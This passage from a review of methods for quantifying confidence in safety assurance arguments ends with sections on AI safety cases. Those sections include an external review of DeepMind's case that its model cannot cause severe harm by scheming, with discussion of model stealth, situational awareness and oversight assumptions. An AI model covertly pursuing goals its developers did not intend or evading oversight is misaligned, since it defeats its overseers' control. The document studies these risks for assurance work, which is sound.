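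conf(parent) = k × h(conf(S₁), …, conf(Sₙ)) × conf(W).

Here h is the rule for combining the subclaims, and k is the strength of the inference, which equals 1 unless assessors choose another value. If a step has one subclaim at 0.8, an inference strength of 0.95 and a side-claim at 0.9, confidence in the parent claim is 0.684.

The rule h depends on how the subclaims are related. In the example of unreachable code, testing has fallen slightly short of the coverage the developers wanted, so they add static analysis. The two techniques work differently and should miss different things. A scenario remains a concern only if it escapes both, so for independent techniques the doubts multiply:

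doubt(parent) = doubt(S₁) × … × doubt(Sₙ).

With 95% confidence from testing and 90% from static analysis, the doubts are 5% and 10%. Their product is 0.5%, which leaves 99.5% confidence.

The logical test still joins these subclaims with "and". Bloomfield and Rushby accept the parent claim only when people have judged both subclaims sound, so a reviewer who dislikes one subcase cannot simply rely on the other. The confidence calculation takes the union of the concerns that the two techniques eliminate, which corresponds to "or", because either technique is enough to rule out a given scenario. The two treatments are compatible because the logical test establishes whether every part of the argument holds, while the calculation estimates how many ways of being wrong are left.

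The figure of 99.5% can be too high even if the techniques are independent. Each input is a probability P(C | E), which depends partly on what the assessors believed before they saw the evidence. Suppose they initially gave the claim a probability of 0.8, and that testing alone would raise it to 0.95 and static analysis alone to 0.9. If the two results are independent both when the claim is true and when it is false, Bayes' rule gives a combined probability of about 0.977. The remaining doubt is 2.3%, more than four times the 0.5% that the formula gives, because multiplying the doubts counts the assessors' initial belief twice.

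Subclaims about separate hazards, components or operating conditions need a different rule, since each one addresses its own part of the concern. If wᵢ is the share of the total concern in part i, and cᵢ is the confidence within that part, then

conf(parent) = w₁c₁ + … + wₙcₙ.

In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from a second hazard alone, and 10% from everything else, including both hazards together. Confidence in the three parts is 90%, 95% and 80%, which gives a weighted average of 90.5%. Confidence of 99% in the side-claim that the parts are separate and complete reduces this to 89.6%.

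An assessor could easily put the wrong number into this formula. The 80% has to be the proportion of the concern in the third part that the evidence has eliminated. The three parts then leave doubts of 6%, 1.5% and 2%, a total of 9.5%. If 80% were the probability that the third subclaim is true, the answer would be impossible, because a safe system has to control all its hazards, and so "the system is safe" cannot be more probable than the least probable subclaim. Bloomfield and Rushby say that each confidence is relative to its own part, but elsewhere in the same report they define confidence in a claim as the probability that it is true.

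Often nobody knows how far two pieces of evidence overlap. In the worst case, the weaker one eliminates only concerns that the stronger one has already eliminated. This gives a conservative bound:

conf(parent) ≥ max(conf(S₁), …, conf(Sₙ)).

If two subclaims each have 49% confidence, multiplying their doubts gives a combined doubt of about 26%, and so a confidence of 74%. The true figure could be anywhere from 49%, if the subclaims overlap completely, to 98%, if they do not overlap at all. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest trying the alternatives and investigating further if the difference matters.

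When subclaims build on one another in sequence, all of them are necessary, and the usual probability rule for "and" applies:

conf(parent) = conf(S₁) × conf(S₂ | S₁) × conf(S₃ | S₁ ∧ S₂).

Bloomfield and Rushby compare the rules on a step whose three subclaims have confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, leaving out the side-claim.

| Rule | What it assumes about the subclaims | Confidence in the parent claim |
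|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | All are needed; any dependence is possible | 0.55 |
| Product | All are needed and they are independent | 0.612 |
| Cumulative | Each depends on the earlier ones (conditional values 0.89 and 0.95) | 0.761 |
| Average | They cover separate parts of equal weight | 0.85 |
| Weighted average | They cover separate parts with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.865 |
| Bound for overlap | The weaker ones add nothing to the strongest | 0.9 |
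| Diversity | They eliminate concerns independently | 0.997 |

The report's printed formula for the weighted average swaps the last two terms, which would give 0.86.

The remaining doubt ranges from 45% to 0.3%, a factor of 150, so the choice of rule can matter far more than small errors in the estimates. That choice depends on human judgement about how the subclaims are related. Five of the seven results are higher than the product, which Bloomfield and Rushby treated in 2022 as the top of the reasonable range.

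### The effect of a doubtful side-claim

Whichever rule they use, assessors multiply the result by their confidence in the side-claim. For unreachable code, the side-claim is that testing and static analysis are sufficiently diverse and independent. If assessors are 90% confident of this, the 99.5% falls to about 89.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby comment that diversity adds little when confidence in the side-claim is low. But this result is below the 95% that testing gave alone, so adding static analysis appears to reduce confidence, a fault the old method shared.

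Multiplying gives the parent claim no credit at all in the cases where the side-claim is false. This is reasonable for some side-claims. If the drone's analysts missed a serious hazard, evidence about the other hazards gives little reason to call the drone safe. But if testing and static analysis turn out to overlap, the test results are as good as they were before. Bloomfield and Rushby's own bound for overlapping evidence then gives at least 95%. Weighing the two possibilities gives

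0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95 ≈ 0.99.

So in this example multiplication is too harsh, provided that overlap is the only thing that could be wrong with the side-claim.

In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) have assessors judge the conclusion twice, once supposing that an assumption holds and once supposing that it fails, and then combine the two judgements according to their confidence in the assumption. Herd and colleagues also distinguish pooling several sources of evidence for one claim from joining different claims. They use subjective logic, which divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, so that a lack of evidence does not count as evidence against a claim.

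Bloomfield and Rushby consider subjective logic a poor fit for Assurance 2.0, but considering both possibilities requires only ordinary probability. In the conclusion of their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby use a formula of the same form to estimate a system's overall risk:

R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂,

where P is confidence in the argument, R₁ is the risk if the argument is correct, and R₂ is the risk without it. Multiplying by the side-claim is equivalent to setting the second term of such a formula to zero. This gives a safe lower bound on confidence, but it can rank a weaker argument above a stronger one, as it does here. That is a serious drawback because Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the numbers partly for comparing arguments.

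### Subclaims that depend on one another

An example from an AI safety case shows why the choice of rule matters. The parent claim is that a developer can detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take the AI system offline within seven days. The three subclaims are that monitoring detects the attack within one day, that staff update the safety case within five days of detection, and that the developer takes the system offline within one day of the top claim becoming false. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* gives these subclaims confidences of 48%, 81% and 56%, based on probabilities assumed for illustration.

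The doubts add up to 115%, so the sum-of-doubts method gives zero confidence. Multiplying the confidences gives about 21.8%. Bloomfield and Rushby regard this as the exact answer, because the wording of the subclaims already makes the later stages conditional on the earlier ones. If an assessor mistakenly treated the three stages as diverse evidence for the same claim, the result would be about 96%.

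The 21.8% figure is exact only for the claim that every stage meets its own deadline. The developer could still finish within seven days if one stage ran late and another finished early, so the figure is a lower bound for the parent claim. It also depends on whether assessors estimated conditional probabilities. This matters because the same people and budget may support all three stages, which would make success at one stage more likely after success at the previous one.

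For more complicated dependencies, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian belief network, a graph in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows a dependence. Assessors estimate the conditional probabilities for each node, and software calculates the consequences. In their example, engineers derive both the software and the test oracle from one specification. If the specification is wrong, both may be wrong, and faulty software may pass its tests. The argument diagram does not show this connection. With a network, assessors can suppose that the software is faulty and see how likely it is to pass anyway. Bloomfield and Rushby use the network to find that the oracle is the weak point and that evidence about whether the specification is testable would help.

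Bloomfield and Rushby admit that the probabilities in this example were "plucked from the air", and they value the exercise mainly for what it shows about the relationships. Software cannot generate the network from the argument, because the argument does not record the dependencies, so somebody has to design each network. They therefore reserve networks for the steps that need them. For most purposes they would prefer a separately justified theory of how particular kinds of evidence, such as testing and static analysis, combine, and they think one of the simpler formulas will often do as a conservative approximation.

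## The dispute over whether confidence can be quantified

### The uses of a number

The formulas use only simple arithmetic, but critics doubt that such calculations show how far to trust a case. Bloomfield and Rushby defend numbers mainly as a guide to how much assurance work a less critical system needs. Such decisions also arise outside aviation. The standard IEC 61508 sets four levels for programmable electronics, and ISO 26262 sets four for cars.

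Vague words carry risks too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American decision-makers read different meanings into an assessment that the plan had a "fair chance", and Bloomfield and Rushby say this contributed to the failure. They also cite the breakup of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 as an example of the risk of using numbers. Engineers had worried about its O-ring seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty.

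Quantifying confidence can also show that a small doubt about a claim matters more than the claim itself. Bloomfield (2024), in *Using Assurance Cases for a Go/No Go Decision*, estimates a system's expected failure rate by averaging its target rate and a worst-case rate, weighted by confidence that the system meets the target. Suppose the target is one failure in a million demands, the worst case is one in a thousand, and assessors are 99% confident. The expected rate is then about 11 in a million, and ten of those 11 come from the 1% doubt, so making the target stricter would hardly lower it. Bloomfield adds that such numbers are for exploring trade-offs and should not be used to decide the verdict.

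### From confidence to reliability

Prior confidence also matters because testing alone would take about 115,000 years to show the reliability that aircraft need. Bloomfield's colleagues at the Centre for Software Reliability have studied how to combine tests with a judgement that the software is free of critical faults.

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, start from the probability that the software has no fault that could cause a safety failure. If a system will face 10,000 independent demands in its lifetime, engineers would have to show that it fails on no more than one demand in 100,000 to be 90% sure of no accident. A 90% probability that it has no such faults gives at least the same assurance, because software without them would handle any number of demands safely.

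Users would still want to know how badly the software might behave if it does have faults. Let q be the probability that faulty software fails on any one demand. After n demands without a failure, the chance of surviving m more is

[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ].

Nobody has good data on q, so Strigini and Povyakalo use whichever value gives the lowest result. If q were large, the tests would almost certainly have exposed the faults. If q were tiny, the faults would hardly ever matter. The worst value lies in between, and they prove that spreading the probability over several values of q cannot make the prediction any lower. Their formula gives these lower bounds:

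| P before testing | Another n demands without failure | Another 10n | Any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.9 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a new airliner initially needs assurance only for the first few months and the first few aircraft, rather than for its whole lifetime. Operating experience can then support longer predictions. On this basis they suggest that 10,000 hours of testing might be adequate.

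The bounds are conservative with respect to q but not P, so the prediction will be too high if assessors overestimate P. Strigini and Povyakalo acknowledge that evidence about how often a development process yields fault-free software is not widely available. They also say that experts judge probabilities well mainly when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. They use this to argue against asking experts for a full distribution of failure rates, but it is equally a reason to distrust an expert's value for P. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini proposed an experiment to validate the inference from confidence in fault-freeness to failure-free operation.

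### Graydon and Holloway's study

Two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway, have made the most detailed case against calculating confidence. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016; journal version 2017), they examined 12 methods from 15 papers. Five of the methods use Bayesian belief networks, and one uses weighted averages. The other six use Dempster–Shafer theory or related approaches, which distinguish a lack of evidence from evidence against a claim.

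Most of the papers supported their method with an example that gave a plausible result. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the examples where they could, then altered them to look for implausible results. They kept the original structures and rules as far as possible, so that nobody could blame a bad result on misuse. They found counterexamples for nine of the 12 methods. Two of the other three methods had no example they could replicate, and the third method's example did not lend itself to a plausible variant. In their 2024 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby say that all 12 methods can give implausible results, which overstates the finding.

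Graydon and Holloway put at least as much weight on the lack of evidence that the methods work as on counterexamples, which show that a method can go wrong but not how often. Only two of the methods had any empirical support. In one experiment, 31 students judged short arguments on a five-point scale. The calculated answers typically differed from the students' own by between 0.66 and 1.10 points, depending on the type of argument. When students judged the same argument again, their answers changed by almost as much. Graydon and Holloway call this encouraging, but the researchers had used the same data to set the method's parameters and to test it. In the other study, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that a method would make assessments more accurate and eight were neutral, but their opinions do not measure accuracy. Graydon and Holloway conclude that these methods need further validation before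 they help decide whether a critical system enters service. To show that a method works better than the alternatives, its proponents would need controlled experiments or historical studies.

### Three tests and the replies

In December 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby said that their new method is not susceptible to the counterexamples. In one, a step has 20 subclaims, 19 with high confidence and one with very little. Most methods still give the parent claim high confidence, and Bloomfield and Rushby admit that theirs does too. If the 19 are at 95% and the last is at 5%, an equally weighted average gives 90.5%. They reply that confidence would never be calculated for this argument, because reviewers would not accept the weak subclaim as true and the argument would fail the logical test.

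This works for a subclaim at 5%. At 70%, however, some reviewers might accept it as plausible, since the logical test has no figure below which they must reject a claim. The average for the 20 subclaims is then about 94%, compared with 95% if all were equally strong, so the result for the parent claim barely shows the weakness. Estimating probabilities can expose such subclaims, as Bloomfield and Rushby say it will, but only if assessors look at the individual estimates or use the old product rule as a warning.

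Another counterexample changes only how developers divide an argument. Two subclaims with 95% and 50% confidence average 72.5%. If ten smaller subclaims replace the 95% subclaim, each also at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%, although nobody has learned anything about the system. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived. They expect arguments to divide naturally, and they say confidence in each part would adjust. For example, a tenth of a test campaign justifies less confidence than the whole campaign.

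Their reply is weak. Confidence in each of the ten parts would have to fall to about 75% to keep the average at 72.5%, and nothing in the method ensures that it will. If the original subclaim says that the design controls ten hazards, a subclaim about just one of them is at least as probable, so confidence might even rise. Bloomfield and Rushby's own weighted average offers a better answer. If the original subclaim accounted for half the concern, its ten replacements should share that half at 5% each, which keeps the result at 72.5%. The distortion comes from weighting every subclaim equally, which assessors may be tempted to do when they cannot estimate the shares.

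The hazard-list example shows a more serious fault. In a method by Zhao and colleagues, the claim that a system is safe depends on eliminating two hazards and on having a complete list of hazards. With 85% confidence that the list is complete, confidence in safety is about 89.5%. Reducing confidence in the list to 0.01% lowers confidence in safety only to 86.4%, even though the list is then almost certainly incomplete.

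Bloomfield and Rushby would reject this argument as unsound, but their method also clearly passes the test of sensitivity here. With 90% confidence in the subclaims and 85% in the hazard list, it gives an overall confidence of 76.5%. If confidence in the list falls to 0.01%, the result falls to 0.009%. That figure makes sense only as a lower bound, because a system with a bad hazard list may still be safe.

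Checking soundness first therefore keeps extreme inputs out of the calculation, but reviewers must still make the difficult judgements. It also does not provide the evidence Graydon and Holloway asked for. The 2025 report supports the new method with worked examples, the kind of support they had found inadequate in the earlier papers. An experiment could compare the calculated confidence with later experience of the systems, or test whether assessors who use the method find more weaknesses than those who do not.

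### Practitioners and the knowledge behind a number

People who work on assurance cases are also sceptical of quantifying confidence. In an interview study published in a journal in 2025, Diemert and colleagues found that practitioners most often gained confidence through peer review, defeaters and checklists, and that they preferred qualitative methods. Some doubted that a nuanced assessment could be "reduced to a number", or that the numbers would be trustworthy. They also complained about extra work, poor guidance and subjective results.

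The nineteen interviews show what a new method would have to overcome, but not how widespread these views are. Nor does distrust of a method prove that it is inaccurate. Bloomfield and Rushby hope that simple calculations used alongside reviews will ease the doubts. Simplicity should reduce the work, but practitioners who doubt the results will need evidence that they are trustworthy.

Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), from the assurance company DNV and two Norwegian universities, raise a different objection in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*. They point out that a probability does not show how somebody arrived at it. One assessor may give a claim 90% after studying years of data, and another may give the same figure on a hunch. The calculation handles both figures in the same way, so the result for the top claim does not reflect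 the difference.

Hafver and colleagues would instead call a claim true or false only when the knowledge behind it is strong. The evidence must come from a trusted source and a suitable method, point consistently in one direction, and have an uncontroversial interpretation. Otherwise the claim is uncertain, unless there are reliable ways to enforce it or detect when it fails. Assessors may then treat it as an assumption. In their example, tests show that software detects cracks in images as well as experts looking at the same images. But experts might find more cracks when they inspect the real structure, so the claim that the software matches a physical inspection is uncertain.

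The approach resembles the logical side of Assurance 2.0, which inspired it. Hafver and colleagues have not yet tested it on real cases. It also does not provide the degrees of confidence that Bloomfield and Rushby want for comparing savings, because one uncertain claim can make the top claim uncertain regardless of the other evidence. Hafver and colleagues are willing to give this up, since they think nobody should accept an argument while uncertainties remain.

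They do mention a numerical version of their rule. If A is the argument from the subclaims and B is the side-claim, then

P(C) = P(A) × P(B) + 0.5 × (1 − P(B)),

where 0.5 stands for complete ignorance. In the hazard-list example, 0.01% confidence in the list would give about 50% confidence in safety. This is more sensible than either 86.4% or 0.009%, because an argument that has collapsed leaves the question open. But it also shows the problem that worries Hafver and colleagues. A reader who sees 50% cannot tell whether it reflects balanced evidence or none at all, and they advise against using the formula.

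### Trying the method on AI systems

Two studies by the AI Governance Taskforce of Arcadia Impact, a British organisation, show how these difficulties arise in practice. In February 2025, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applied Assurance 2.0 to a case that an AI model cannot significantly help cyberattackers. The team wanted probability estimates that outsiders could reproduce. They used a version of the Delphi method in which a panel of language models, instead of experts, gave estimates and revised them over several rounds.

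This makes it easier to repeat an estimate and read the reasons for it, but a repeatable estimate can still be wrong. Models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts. The difficulty that Strigini and Povyakalo describe for human experts also applies to these models, because nobody has a long record of outcomes for new kinds of AI-enabled attack.

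The team also proposed a way to decide which defeaters to investigate first. Developers would consider how likely each one is to be right, how much it would reduce confidence in the top claim, whether it threatens the argument's logic, and how much work it would take to resolve. Rough numbers can help even if their absolute values are unreliable, because developers only need to put the defeaters in a reasonable order.

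The team also calculated overall confidence for a small fragment of the case with seven components. It found that 95% confidence in the fragment required about 99.3% confidence in each component. Multiplying the components' confidences gave nearly the same answer as adding their doubts. The team thought such figures would be very hard to reach for judgements about future events, and harder still for a complete case.

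Bloomfield and Rushby have since withdrawn both rules for general use. Under the new method, the requirement depends on how the components are related. Seven subclaims covering separate parts of the concern would need an average of 95%, while seven fully independent lines of evidence for the same claim would need only about 35% each. But the team's calculation treated the components as independent claims that all have to be true, and multiplication is still correct for such claims, so the new method would not make this fragment easier to support. Developers could lower the requirement by changing the argument, for instance by adding a second, independent way to detect an attack.

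The taskforce's later study did not calculate confidence. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, which concluded that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reviewed it using Assurance 2.0. Six people spent about four person-months on the review and had little contact with DeepMind. They applied the standard appropriate to a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case for one.

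DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm. It then used tests to argue that the model lacks at least one of these abilities. The reviewers listed 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already identified. One new defeater was that a model need not work out its situation if its instructions or tools supply the information. The reviewers also objected that DeepMind had mainly tested the model by itself, whereas a deployed system may have tools and memory that make it more capable.

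DeepMind had also assumed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers cited two accidents as counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows systems, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Only the CrowdStrike outage exceeds the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm, but one example is enough to refute the assumption as DeepMind worded it.

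When they weighed the test results, the reviewers used words such as "moderate" and "weak" confirmation rather than point estimates, because the probabilities would be highly subjective and the evidence overlapped. For example, nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness required the model to realise that it had to change a configuration file. The reviewers found moderate confirmation that the model performs poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak confirmation that it lacks the relevant abilities in real use. The two people who did the weighing found the process valuable, but its outputs were not directly useful.

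Barrett and colleagues did not assess confidence in the top claim, because the argument was not yet sound and its defeaters remained unresolved. DeepMind had called its own defeaters important but still expected the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers took this to mean that DeepMind had accepted them as residual risks, and objected that it had neither estimated the risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

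Calculating overall confidence would have settled little at this stage. Suppose assessors were 80% confident that the model lacks the necessary stealth and 80% confident that it lacks the necessary awareness, and that the two judgements are independent. If lacking either ability is enough to prevent severe harm, overall confidence is 96%. But the reviewers thought that a model with only one of the abilities could still cause severe harm, and they recommended that the case establish the absence of both. Overall confidence then falls to 64%. DeepMind and the reviewers would have to agree on which abilities a model needs to cause severe harm before they could choose between the two figures.
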